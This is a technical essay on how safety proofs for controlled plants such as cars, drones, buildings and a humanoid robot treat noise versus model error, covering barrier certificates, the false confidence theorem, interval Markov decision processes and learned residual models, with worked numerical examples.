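If engineers repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, at least 95 per cent of the resulting bounds would be true. This 95 per cent is the level of confidence in the proof, not the plant's failure rate. Once the data are collected, the bound is either true or false for that plant, and if it is false, the plant may fail on every run.

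Even a proof about noise alone usually depends on data. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness is uncertain.

### Nested statements

*Data-driven Safe Control of Uncertain Linear Systems Under Aleatory Uncertainty* (Modares, 2022) guarantees, with a stated confidence over the sampled data, that the system is safe with a given probability over the noise. It assumes a linear plant with zero-mean Gaussian noise of unknown covariance. The method estimates the covariance from N noise samples, computes a margin of error for the estimate, and designs a controller that is safe for every covariance within that margin. The confidence level covers only sampling error,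 so it no longer applies if the noise has a nonzero mean. The margin is also proportional to the square of the largest possible noise value, which is infinite for Gaussian noise, so the result strictly requires bounded noise.

In this method, the inner probability for a whole run is the product of the probabilities for each step. If each step is safe with probability 0.96, the guaranteed probability of safety over 100 steps is only 0.017. Modares acknowledges that the risk can become unacceptable over long periods and relies on a finite planning horizon.

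An engineer can combine nested probability levels into one number. Lavaei's spacecraft had a certified safety probability of 0.93 with 96 per cent confidence in the data. For one fresh data set followed by one run, the probability of failure is at most 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.07, or about 0.11. This bound does not apply to the failure rate over repeated runs of one spacecraft, because all those runs depend on the same data set.

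Once the two probability levels are combined into a single number, they cannot be recovered from it. If at least 99 per cent of vehicles each have a safety probability of at least 0.97, the fleet average is at least 0.96. An average of 0.96 guarantees much less about individual vehicles. By Markov's inequality, at most 8 per cent of them fail on at least half their missions, but a few could fail on every mission.

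Engineers in other fields often keep the levels separate for this reason. *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics* proposes the epistemic probability of an aleatory probability as a design measure and applies it to the swaying of a tall building in wind. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee's methodology requires analysts to show users all of the epistemic uncertainty. However, *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) uses simple examples to show that two-stage simulations, which separate the levels, can mislead analysts about how much confidence the estimated probabilities deserve.

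### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Suppose an operator has 1,000 vehicles, and 4 per cent of missions fail. In a uniform fleet, each mission fails independently with probability 0.04, whichever vehicle flies it. In a mixed fleet, 40 vehicles fail on every mission and the other 960 never fail. A mission by a randomly chosen vehicle is safe with probability 0.96 in both fleets.

After 50 missions per vehicle, about 13 per cent (0.96⁵⁰) of the uniform fleet has never failed, compared with 96 per cent of the mixed fleet. If a failure destroys the vehicle, the operator loses about 870 vehicles from the uniform fleet and 40 from the mixed fleet.

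The operator should therefore treat the two fleets differently. One test mission per vehicle finds every faulty vehicle in the mixed fleet, and the remaining 960 are perfectly safe. In the uniform fleet the same test doesn't help, since a vehicle that passes is still as likely to fail next time as any other. After a harmless failure, such as an aborted landing, a second attempt with the same vehicle makes sense in the uniform fleet but is useless in the mixed one. To reduce failures in a mixed fleet, the operator should measure each vehicle, for instance by weighing every drone, whereas a uniform fleet needs a better controller or larger safety margins.

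The choice of tests also determines what an engineer can learn. If each of 100 vehicles flies once, both fleets produce about four failures, so the engineer cannot tell them apart. If each flies twice, about four vehicles in the mixed fleet fail both times, compared with an expected 0.16 in the uniform fleet. An engineer who flies one vehicle 1,000 times learns a lot about that vehicle but very little about a mixed fleet, because there is a 96 per cent chance that the chosen vehicle never fails.

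Model error tends to make some vehicles in a fleet riskier than others, because an incorrect mass or a misaligned wheel stays with its vehicle. An engineer who models these errors as random noise is describing a fleet in which every vehicle has the same risk.

### Dependence from shared ignorance

The vehicles in a fleet may also share one unknown flaw. Suppose there is a 4 per cent probability that the design has a flaw that makes all 1,000 vehicles fail on the first mission, and that none fail otherwise. The expected number of failures on that mission is still 40, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

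Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it. They note that the label matters in practice for engineering risk analysis because ignorance of a shared quantity makes events dependent. An analyst who models that ignorance as a separate random term for each event will miss the dependence.

The mistake can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose an operator sends two vehicles on a mission that needs only one of them. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.0016. If they share the design flaw, the second vehicle provides no protection, and both fail with probability 0.04, which is 25 times as high. If the mission needs both vehicles, assuming independence is pessimistic because it gives a failure probability of 0.078 instead of 0.04.

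The time steps of a single run are dependent in the same way because they share one model error. Redrawing that error at every step removes the dependence, which has the effects described in the previous section.

### Full and partial information

A residual that looks random to one observer may be certain to another. Suppose it is a function g(x, z) of the measured state x and a hidden state z, with no noise. Given both x and z, its variance is zero. Given only x, it has a distribution with mean

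E[e | x] = ∫ g(x, z) p(z | x) dz

where p(z | x) describes how often each hidden value occurs together with x. This distribution is not a property of the plant alone. The controller influences both x and z, so a new controller can change p(z | x) and with it the apparent noise.

A small correlation between the residual and the state can invalidate a certificate. In the lane example, let e = 0.02z, where z has mean zero and standard deviation 1, and let the car's position x have a standard deviation of 14 centimetres. Under the controller that produced the record, z was independent of x, so the residual's mean was zero at every position. Suppose a faster controller excites the hidden state a little, so that x and z become jointly Gaussian with correlation r. The mean residual at position x is then 0.02·r·x/0.14, or about 0.14rx. Condition 4 allows an average outward push of about one per cent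 of x, so it fails once r exceeds about 0.07. The residual's standard deviation is still two centimetres, and an engineer would need roughly 800 independent transitions for a correlation of 0.07 to be two standard errors from zero.

A safety proof can still average over a hidden state z if it uses the distribution of z given the whole history x₀, …, x_k under the controller that will run. The overall frequency of z in an old record is not enough.

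The probability is taken over the starting values of z as well as the noise, so these values must vary between runs as the average assumes. If the car whose residuals come from the binary digits of a hidden number starts every run from the same number, all runs are identical, and 0.96 cannot be the fraction that are safe. If z is a vehicle's mass, averaging over z gives a probability for the fleet and not for any one vehicle. The average must also match how operators use the system. An average over ordinary weather is wrong for rescue drones that fly mostly in storms, even if it was correct for the test flights.

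If condition 4 holds given both x and z, the guarantee applies to every starting value of z, so none of these precautions is necessary.

### The false confidence theorem

Satellite operators face a similar problem when they estimate the probability of a collision from noisy tracking data. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) examines probability dilution, in which worse data make a collision seem less likely.

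Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, analyse a simplified version. The true displacement between two satellites at their closest approach is a point in a plane, and they collide if its length is less than their combined radius R. The operator measures the displacement with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ in each direction. With a flat prior, which treats all displacements as equally plausible beforehand, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the measurement. The probability of collision is highest when the measured displacement is exactly zero, where it equals

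1 − exp(−R²/(2σ²))

If σ is 3.5 times R, this maximum is 0.04. The operator then reports a probability of at least 0.96 that the satellites will miss each other, whatever the measurement shows and even if they are heading straight for each other.

The false confidence theorem generalises this observation. Let Π_D(A) be the posterior probability of a set A, given data D, and assume that the posterior density is bounded for almost all data. In the form given by Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, the theorem holds for every true value θ and all numbers α and p between 0 and 1. There is then a set A of positive size that does not contain θ, but for which

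P_D[ Π_D(A) ≥ 1 − α | θ ] ≥ p

The proof takes A to be everything outside a small neighbourhood of the true value θ. The claim that the unknown lies in A is therefore false, yet the posterior gives it a high probability for most data sets. For a single unknown with a Gaussian posterior of standard deviation σ, the posterior probability that the unknown lies within 0.05σ of its true value is never above 0.04, so the false claim that it lies farther away always gets at least 0.96.

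Nobody would base a decision on that claim, and Carmichael and Williams agree that such sets are not alarming by themselves. They look for cases where the affected claims matter and find the worst among nonlinear functions of several unknowns. In one example, the unknown is the ratio of two Gaussian means, with a true value of 10. With 100 observations for each mean, the false claim that the ratio lies outside the range from 6 to 14 received a posterior probability of at least 0.95 in more than 80 per cent of simulated data sets. Such ratios occur in control. For instance, a car with a constant offset b settles at b/(1 − a), and an engineer may have to estimate both b and a.

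Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, identifies a geometric cause. With Gaussian data and a flat prior, the posterior tends to give too much probability to the outside of a convex region when the true value lies on the region's boundary, unless the region is a half-space. Colliding displacements form a disc, so "no collision" is the outside of such a region.

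For the car with a constant offset, the bias is reversed, and poor data and a flat prior make the car look less safe because the safe offsets form an interval of ±1.58 centimetres. If the standard error of the estimated offset is two centimetres, the posterior probability of safety cannot exceed 0.57. False confidence is therefore mainly a danger when the unsafe possibilities occupy a small region surrounded by safe ones. Examples include a drone passing an obstacle at an uncertain position and a hidden vibration that causes trouble only within a narrow band of frequencies.

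Cunen and colleagues recommend a confidence distribution instead of a posterior. The confidence that the satellites will collide is the probability of measuring a distance larger than the observed one if the true distance were exactly R. With R = 2, σ = 2.5 and a measured distance of 5, the confidence in a collision is 0.222, while the posterior probability is just under 0.05. When the true distance is R, the method gives more than 95 per cent confidence in a miss for only 5 per cent of data sets.

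Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, object that this reliability extends only to one-sided claims, such as the claim that a distance exceeds a given value. They simulate satellites with a true distance of 2 and find that a confidence distribution tends to support the false claim that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. The objection is correct, but it matters little for a safety certificate, because "This plant's failure probability is at most 0.04" is a one-sided claim. An engineer can therefore aim for a confidence bound on that one quantity.

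### The Bayesian reply

*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, an online essay, distinguishes poor tracking of satellites from real random motion. Random pushes from the satellites' own jets would make a direct hit less likely, but noisier measurements don't change the satellites' paths. An engineer who models an unknown mass as random gusts similarly treats a lack of knowledge as random motion.

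Several commenters below the essay defend the Bayesian calculation. Most pairs of satellites never collide, so someone who knows almost nothing about a given pair should assign a low probability to a collision. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can safely predict that their ticket will lose. The commenters argue that the theorem only shows that one can draw a tiny circle around a bullet hole after the shot and note that nobody expected the bullet to land there.

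This is a good reply if nature draws θ from the prior, because 96 per cent of all claims with a posterior probability of 0.96 are then true. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds θ fixed and repeats only the data. But *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2012) stresses that the guarantee depends on knowing the prior from which nature draws. If an engineer believes that the cars' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.77 centimetres, she will calculate a probability of 0.96 that a car stays in the lane for 100 steps. If the true standard deviation is two centimetres, only 57 per cent of the cars stay in.

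The reply also does not justify a certificate that treats a constant model error as noise. According to *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis*, the Bayesian school claims that a single probability distribution can represent uncertainty of any origin. But that distribution has to cover the whole run, and anyone who believes the offset is constant must treat the residuals at different steps as dependent. For the car, a Bayesian would report a probability of 0.57 with a Gaussian offset of two centimetres and zero with the two steady crosswinds. The certified 0.96 is calculated by assuming that the residuals are independent, which contradicts the belief that the offset is constant.

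A degree of belief also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One of the commenters notes that a 99.9 per cent probability of a miss may come from a precise measurement or from hardly any measurement at all, and only the first is reassuring. A Bayesian can show the difference by calculating how much new data would be likely to change the probability, but a certificate that contains only the number omits this information. According to Cunen and colleagues, experienced satellite analysts already allow for this by treating a high collision probability as a warning without treating a low one as a guarantee of safety.

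According to the essay, Balch and colleagues instead propose drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position that contains the true position with probability 1 − α, and manoeuvring whenever two regions overlap. In the long run, collisions then occur in at most a fraction 2α of close approaches. When the tracking is poor, however, this rule leads to many unnecessary manoeuvres.

An engineer making a single decision may have only a degree of belief, and it is reasonable to act on it. If the engineer offers that belief as a certificate, others have to trust the engineer's prior, and they can check whether that trust is justified only by seeing whether about 96 per cent of such claims turn out to be true. A regulator would need results from many different designs to do this, because even thousands of runs with one design all share the same θ.

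## Proofs that bound model error as a set and keep noise separate

Some safety proofs treat the model error as an unknown member of a set and use probabilities only for the noise. Such a proof holds for every plant in the set, so it does not depend on how likely each one is. A regulator can rarely check an engineer's prior over possible plants, but can weigh a drone to see whether its mass lies within a stated range.

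### The barrier condition with a set

For a fixed controller, write the next state as

x⁺ = f̂(x) + d + v

where d is the model error and v is the noise. The engineer supplies a set D(x) that contains every value d can take at state x. Condition 4 of the barrier theorem then becomes

E[B(f̂(x) + d + v)] ≤ B(x) + β for every x in the safe set and every d in D(x)

The average is taken over the noise alone. The other three conditions stay the same. The supermartingale argument still holds, because B rises by at most β on average whatever value the error d takes. The error may be constant, vary with the state or depend on hidden states.

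The zero-mean assumption was doubtful for the whole residual, but it holds by definition for the noise v. The engineer instead has to justify the set D(x) and the limit on the variance of v.

Bounding the error by a set also avoids treating a constant error as if it were redrawn at every step, because the worst case covers all sequences of errors in the set, including those in which the error never changes.

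### The lane example with a bounded error

Let the car obey x⁺ = ax + d + v with a = 0.99, |d| ≤ ε and noise of standard deviation σ. For B(x) = x², the worst error pushes outwards with full strength, so B grows by at most

(a|x| + ε)² + σ² − x² = −(1 − a²)x² + 2aε|x| + ε² + σ²

This expression is largest at |x| = aε/(1 − a²), where it equals

β = ε²/(1 − a²) + σ²

The division by 1 − a², which is 0.0199, makes model error about fifty times as expensive as noise of the same size. With σ = 0.02 and a start in the middle of the lane, the certified probabilities for 100 steps are:

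| Largest model error ε | β | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 (1 mm) | 0.00045 | 0.955 |
| 0.005 (5 mm) | 0.00166 | 0.834 |
| 0.01 (1 cm) | 0.00543 | 0.457 |
| 0.02 (2 cm) | 0.0205 | no guarantee |

The last row is correct, not merely cautious, because a constant push of two centimetres takes the car out of its lane at step 69. The set also covers the hidden state z, which picked up 0.2 per cent of the car's deviation and made the loop unstable. If z starts at zero, it stays within two centimetres while the car is in its lane, so ε = 0.02 and the car again gets no guarantee.

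Without noise, a simpler argument shows that the car stays in its lane forever. If |x| < 1 and ε ≤ 0.01, then |x⁺| < 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. For the same noise-free car, the quadratic barrier proves only that the car stays in its lane for 100 steps with probability at least 0.497. This bound assumes the largest increase in the barrier's value at every step, although that increase occurs only when the car is about half a metre from the middle.

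### Separate calculations for error and noise

Some of this loss is avoidable. Split the car's position into m, which collects the model errors, and s, which collects the noise:

m⁺ = 0.99m + d
s⁺ = 0.99s + v

Both start at zero and their sum is always x. After 100 steps |m| is at most 63.4ε, so the car can leave its lane only if |s| reaches 1 − 63.4ε. Applying the quadratic barrier to s alone gives a certified probability of

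1 − 100σ²/(1 − 63.4ε)²

For an error of five millimetres this is 0.914 instead of 0.834, and for one centimetre it is 0.701 instead of 0.457.

Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, separate bounded disturbances from noise for nonlinear plants. They compare two trajectories that have the same initial state and the same bounded disturbance d, only one of which also receives noise. A probabilistic tube is a sequence of radii r_k such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two trajectories differ by at most r_k at every step k of the run. The engineer shrinks the safe set by r_k at each step and checks that the noise-free trajectory stays inside the smaller set for every possible d. This check involves no probabilities, so the engineer can use any worst-case method.

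They describe d as a disturbance with unknown statistics. The argument also holds for state-dependent model error, because both trajectories receive the same d and the noise-free one must stay safe for every sequence of d.

The size of the tube depends on two quantities. One is a constant L that limits how much the model can stretch the distance between two states in one step. The other is the size of the noise, which has to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that its mean is zero and its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For one state variable and N steps, one version of the radius is

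r_k = σ√((1 − L^(2k))/(1 − L²)) · √(c₁ + c₂ ln(N/δ))

with c₁ = ln(1/(1 − q))/q and c₂ = 2/q for any q between 0 and 1. In the lane example L is 0.99. With δ = 0.002 and q = 0.96, the radius at step 100 is 67 centimetres. A model error of up to five millimetres moves the noise-free car by at most 32 centimetres, so the car stays in its lane with probability at least 0.998. The much better figure relies on the stronger noise assumption. The rare one-metre jumps from the first section also have a standard deviation of two centimetres, but to cover them the formula would need a σ of about 24 centimetres.

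Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated unicycle that had to steer around three obstacles, with a bounded disturbance on its turning rate and added noise. The method certified safety with probability 0.999, and none of 5,000 simulated runs hit an obstacle. In a second test, a predictive controller had to keep a chain of three masses, springs and dampers within its limits. With an older tube based on Markov's inequality, the controller had no feasible plan for δ below 0.04. The new tube let it work at δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated runs stayed within the limits. The second test has noise but no bounded disturbance, so the improvement comes entirely from treating noise better. Some of the conservatism attributed to robustness may therefore come from a crude probability bound.

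### Interval Markov decision processes

A plant with several state variables and obstacles may not have a convenient barrier. Badings and colleagues instead divide the state space into cells and compute how likely the plant is to move from one cell to another. For their drone of 0.75 to 1.25 kg, the method works as follows:

1. They choose a nominal mass of 1 kg. The lightest and heaviest drone give two sets of equations, and the equations for every mass in between are a weighted average of the two.
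2. They divide position and speed into 24 × 20 = 480 cells. Each action consists of steering the nominal drone into a chosen target region. An action is available in a cell only if the nominal drone can reach the target from every state in that cell.
3. For each cell they compute a set that contains every possible epistemic error, their term for model error. The set covers all masses in the range, all states in the cell and all permitted inputs. Because the equations are linear, it is enough to check the extreme values.
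4. They add this set to the target region and shift the result by a sample of the noise. This gives a box that contains the next state whatever the mass is. They repeat this for 20,000 noise samples.
5. The share of boxes that lie entirely inside a cell gives a lower limit on the probability of moving there. The share that at least touch the cell gives an upper limit. They then widen both limits to allow for the finite number of samples.

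The result is an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a finite number of states and actions, and a fixed probability for every move. The interval version gives only a range for each probability. Let V_k(s) be the guaranteed probability of success from cell s at step k. A robust policy solves

V_k(s) = max over actions a of min over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V_{k+1}(s′)

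working backwards from the last step. The minimum runs over all probabilities within the intervals, so it puts as much weight on bad next cells as the intervals allow.

Suppose one way of steering takes the car out of its lane with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003 per step, and another does so with a probability of exactly 0.002. Over 100 steps, the probability that the car stays in its lane is between 0.74 and 0.90 with the first and 0.82 with the second. The robust policy chooses the second because its worst case is better, at 0.82 compared with 0.74.

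If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the guarantee holds for every mass in the range. Because the intervals are estimated from samples, they contain the true probabilities only with a chosen level of confidence. The method requires the noise to be independent and identically distributed, but it doesn't assume a shape for the noise distribution.

To isolate the effect of the uncertain mass, Badings and colleagues set the noise almost to zero. The drone had to reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. They compared the robust controller with a baseline that used the same method but ignored the epistemic error. For each starting state and each actual mass, they simulated the controller and called it unsafe if its success rate was below the guaranteed probability. At the limits of the mass range, the baseline was unsafe for 6 per cent of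 the starting states and the robust controller for none. The robust controller's guarantees also held for masses well outside this range. A second test that also made the spring coefficient uncertain gave similar results.

The case with almost no noise shows how the baseline can go wrong. For the nominal drone, nearly every noise sample leads to the same few cells, so the intervals are narrow. A 0.75 kg drone responds a third more strongly to each command and may land in a different cell, to which the baseline assigns a probability near zero. In the simulated flights at this mass, the baseline left the safe set, while the robust controller reached the goal.

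The test shows that the robust guarantees were true and that some of the baseline's were false. It does not show how much certified probability the robust method gave up. The 6 per cent does not measure how useful the guarantees are either, because a controller with a guaranteed probability of zero is never unsafe by the test's definition.

Probability intervals also help when the only problem is a shortage of noise data. Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions*, simulate a drone flying through turbulence of unknown distribution. When they used the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, the drone succeeded much less often than guaranteed, and the optimiser's curse is a likely reason. The guarantees held when they used intervals instead.

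### Where the set comes from

In the drone example, the set comes from a range of masses that someone can check. Manufacturing tolerances and data sheets give similar ranges for motors, tyres and sensors.

The safe set can sometimes limit the effect of unmodeled dynamics. Badings and colleagues also controlled the temperature of a building with five rooms, each of which had to stay between 18.5 and 23.5 °C. The full model has ten state variables, too many to divide into cells, so they treated each room separately and modelled its neighbours' temperatures, which are hidden states in a single-room model, as a bounded disturbance. While all rooms are within their limits, neighbouring temperatures differ by at most 5 °C, so the bound can fail only after some room has left its range. If each room's certificate gives a probability of 0.99, the probability that all five stay within their ranges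 is therefore at least 0.95.

For a learned model there is usually no such range, so the engineer has to infer the error at new states from the error at recorded ones. This requires an assumption about how quickly the error can change. The simplest is a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on the change in the error per unit of distance. If the error at a recorded state x_i is d(x_i), then

|d(x)| ≤ |d(x_i)| + L·|x − x_i|

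Suppose the engineer has found errors of at most one millimetre at the recorded positions, every point in the lane is within five centimetres of a recorded position, and L is 0.04. Then the error is at most three millimetres everywhere in the lane, and the quadratic barrier certifies 0.915.

Craig Knuth and colleagues at the University of Michigan used a bound of this kind for plants without noise in *Planning With Learned Dynamics* (2021). Their planner keeps the trajectory close to the training data, where the bound is small. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate L from the steepest slopes in random batches of data. The estimate is at least as large as the true L with a chosen probability, if the maxima follow the assumed family of distributions.

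Gaussian process regression offers a band whose width varies with the state. The usual theorem assumes that the unknown function f has a norm of at most M in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel. This norm measures how rough the function is by the kernel's standards, and sharp or rapid changes make it large. If the measurement noise is sub-Gaussian with constant R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

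|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (M + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))))·s(x) for every x

Here μ and s are the posterior mean and standard deviation, and γ measures how much one can learn about f from the data. The band holds for all states at once, so the engineer counts the failure probability δ only once, not at every step. But if the band misses the true function, the certificate may be wrong on every run.

John Skovbekk, Luca Laurenti and colleagues (2025) combine such bands with the cell method in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*. They learn the unknown part of the dynamics from noisy measurements and widen the ranges of the transition probabilities to allow for the regression error.

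The norm assumption differs from the Bayesian assumption that the Gaussian process describes the engineer's beliefs about f. With a squared exponential kernel, a function drawn from the process has an infinite norm with probability 1. An engineer who makes the Bayesian assumption therefore cannot also assume a finite M.

For neural networks, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, derive a bound that is meant to grow with distance from the training data. Their network has two parts. The first is an ordinary network whose weights they rescale during training to keep its Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit. The second consists of splines, which are curves pieced together from polynomials at selected training points. If u₁ and u₂ are the error bounds of the two parts and L₂ is the Lipschitz constant of the second, the total error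 is at most

u₂ + L₂·u₁

The term u₁ is proportional to the distance from the selected points. The term u₂ combines the known error at those points with a standard formula for the error of polynomial interpolation between them. The bound is deterministic, but it assumes the engineer knows how quickly the true function can change.

### Constants that data cannot confirm

A proof needs upper limits on the Lipschitz constant and the RKHS norm, but finite data give only lower limits. Without measurement noise, the steepest slope between two recorded points never exceeds the true Lipschitz constant. Similarly, a Gaussian process fitted exactly to the data has a mean with the smallest RKHS norm of any function through those points. Data can therefore show that an assumed constant is too small, but not that it is large enough.

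Suppose the car's model error is 0.02·sin(20πx) and the engineer measures it every ten centimetres, starting from the middle of the lane. Every measurement is zero, and so is every slope between measurements, although the error reaches two centimetres in between and its true Lipschitz constant is about 1.26. Measuring at random positions would expose this pattern but could still miss a single narrow bump. If the error is nonzero only in a one-centimetre-wide strip of a two-metre-wide lane, 100 random measurements miss it with probability 0.61.

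Ataei and colleagues state that their guarantee requires a valid Lipschitz constant, which in practice they estimate from the training data. To measure the effect of too small a constant, they trained their network on 10·cos(x) with five per cent Gaussian noise and computed the bounds with different fractions of the estimated constant. With the full constant, the true value lay outside the bound at 1.5 per cent of test points, which they attribute to the added noise. This rose to 6.6 per cent with half the constant and 44.5 per cent with a tenth of it, while the average bound shrank from about 9.0 to 0.5.

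The network's root-mean-square error stayed at about 0.58 throughout. An engineer who checked only the fit would have no reason to doubt the smallest constant, and its narrow bounds would give the highest certified probability. In the lane example, if the true constant is 0.2 rather than 0.04, the error can reach 11 millimetres instead of 3. The correct certified probability is then 0.352, but the engineer would still report 0.915.

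Estimating a constant from data therefore moves the difficulty from the noise model to the constant. This is still some progress, because a claim about a maximum slope is specific enough that a single pair of measurements can refute it. The constant may also come from physics. In the drone example, the mass range implies that the error in speed changes by at most τ/3 per unit of input, where τ is the length of a time step. If neither physics nor a specification limits the constant, the assumed value should appear next to the probability in the certificate.

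### The cost of robustness

The second section's objection that worst-case bounds are too conservative was based on a bound for the whole residual. When noise is kept separate, the bound has to cover only the model error. If that bound is five millimetres, the certified probability for the car is at least 0.914, or at least 0.998 with sub-Gaussian noise.

Robustness also takes more computation. For one room of the building, Badings and colleagues compared their method with and without an uncertain radiator output. With the coarsest division into cells, including the uncertainty raised the number of possible transitions from about 85,000 to 101,000, and the computing time stayed under six seconds. With the finest, transitions rose from 52 million to 82 million and computing time from about five minutes to eight. These increases are modest compared with the computation the cell method itself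 requires. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and a joint model of two rooms ran out of memory even with the coarsest division.

The width of the error bounds is a more serious problem. In another test, Ataei and colleagues trained several models with about 200 parameters each on 1,000 samples of cos(x). Their own network had a root-mean-square error of about 0.03. Its error bounds were safe but averaged 2.07, which made them nearly useless. Predicting zero everywhere would give a bound of 1 without any training, because the cosine stays between −1 and 1. A Gaussian process with bounds of three standard deviations had an average bound of only 0.02, but the true value lay outside its bounds at 36 per cent of test points. This test supports the objection for general-purpose bounds on learned models.

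A low certified probability can mean either that the set is too large or that the plant is unsafe. In a simulated anaesthesia problem, Badings and colleagues allowed three parameters of the patient model to vary by ten per cent and tried to keep drug concentrations within limits for 20 steps. Their method gave poor guarantees when the concentration in one of the three compartments started above about 8, with the limit at 10. An engineer can investigate such a case by simulating the most extreme patients in the set. The low figure is justified if any of them fails. Otherwise, a finer division into cells or a tighter set might raise it.

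Bounds that depend on the state remove much of the conservatism. Suppose the model error is at most one per cent of the deviation, as it might be for a steering system of slightly uncertain strength. The controller's correction offsets this error, so β stays at 0.0004 and the certified probability at 0.96, as they would be with no model error. This bound allows errors of up to one centimetre at the edge of the lane. A constant bound of one centimetre lowers the certified probability to 0.457, because it allows errors of that size in the middle of the lane too.

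Such bounds follow from the structure of the error. An error in a drone's mass, for instance, matters little when thrust is low. Badings and colleagues compute a separate error set for each cell to capture how the error depends on the state. But each set allows for every permitted input, including full thrust, even if the chosen action needs only a little. Limiting the set to the inputs that each action can use would make it smaller. To apply the method to a nonlinear plant, the engineer would replace the plant with a linear model and treat the difference as a bounded error. Badings and colleagues say the main challenge there is finding a tight set for that difference, and they expect this to decide whether the method works.

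An engineer can also change the plant so that part of its error becomes noise. Suppose the car's steering rounds every shift to a multiple of two centimetres, so the rounding error is at most one centimetre. If the proof treats that error as a set, alongside the usual two centimetres of noise, the certified probability is the 0.457 from the table. Adding dither allows the proof to treat the error as noise with an expected square of at most 0.0001. β then rises only from 0.0004 to 0.0005, and the certified probability is 0.95.

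## Residual distributions estimated from data

An engineer who has no reliable error set can keep the residual random and use data to estimate its distribution conditional on the current state or recent history. In the lane example, this means estimating the residual's conditional mean m(x) and mean square s²(x) instead of setting m(x) to zero and s²(x) to a constant. This keeps the cross term in the calculation.

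In principle, this approach handles model error as well as noise. If the residual is a fixed function of the state, its distribution given the state is concentrated on a single value, which a good enough model can learn. But the barrier theorem applies only if the learned distribution is correct wherever the certified controller takes the plant, and the data usually come from a different controller.

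### A quadrotor with a swinging load

Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues, in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, train a neural network called a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) on the residuals of a quadrotor. The network maps the current state and a few random numbers to a Gaussian distribution for the residual. Different random numbers give different Gaussians, so their mixture can take many shapes. Averaging over 200 draws gives the residual's mean μ(x) and covariance Σ(x).

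A safety filter, like that of Kumar and colleagues, then makes each command u satisfy

h(F(x, u) + μ(x)) − (λ/2)·tr Σ(x) ≥ αh(x)

Here F(x, u) is the model's prediction, h is a safety margin that is positive inside the safe set, tr Σ(x) is the sum of the residual's variances, and α is slightly below 1. The second term accounts for the curvature of h, which λ bounds, because the average of a concave function is lower than its value at the average state. If μ and Σ are correct, the expected margin after the step is at least αh(x). This inequality serves the same purpose as condition 4.

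In one experiment, the researchers dropped the drone from about two metres and relied on the filter to stop the fall. A filter that ignored the residual violated the safety condition almost immediately. The CVAE filter and a filter with an ordinary neural network that predicted only the mean both kept the drone safe, and they behaved almost identically over at least 50 drops each. The residual varied little between drops, so it was mostly model error, and learning its mean was enough to keep the drone safe.

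The researchers then hung a 0.55 kg load from the drone without adding it to the model. The load's position and velocity were hidden states, so residuals could differ widely at the same measured state. The CVAE filter had no safety violations, but the mean-only filter did. The published averages cover 14 flights. Even if none of 14 flights had a violation, the failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

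A swinging load is unmodeled dynamics rather than noise. Its motion depends on how the drone flies, and a human pilot flew the drone for the two minutes of training data, so the residuals may be distributed differently under the controller. Past residuals also help predict the next one, since a load that has just pulled to the left will soon pull to the right. The supermartingale argument needs the average given that past, and a network that takes only the present state as input cannot provide it.

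In a simulation with noise that grew near the ground, the theorem limited the probability of failure during a two-second flight to 0.82. Over 100 flights, the failure rate was 0.11 with the CVAE, 0.56 with the filter that ignored the residual and 0.69 with the mean-only network. All three rates are below 0.82, so the guarantee contributed little, and this comparison does not test whether the CVAE had learned the right distribution.

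### SHIELD

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, extend the approach to a walking humanoid and add memory. The robot is a Unitree G1, which is 1.32 metres tall, weighs about 40 kg and has 23 actuated joints. Its walking controller receives a commanded velocity and moves the joints. The reduced-order model leaves the joints out. Its state x consists of the robot's position on the floor and its heading, and it predicts that the robot moves exactly as commanded:

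x⁺ = x + Δ·(u + d)

Here Δ is the length of a time step, u is the commanded velocity, and d is the difference between the actual and commanded velocities, so the residual is Δ·d. Since the model does not include the legs, much of d must come from unmodeled dynamics.

SHIELD's CVAE takes the last four states and commands as input. This context window helps it allow for delays and accelerations, and Yang and colleagues report that it greatly improved accuracy. They trained one CVAE for the manufacturer's walking controller and one for a controller of their own, each on about six minutes of walking without obstacles. The method subtracts the predicted mean of d from the user's command, which improves tracking. A filter then adjusts the command so that

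E[h(x⁺) | past] ≥ αh(x)

where h increases with the distance to the nearest obstacle.

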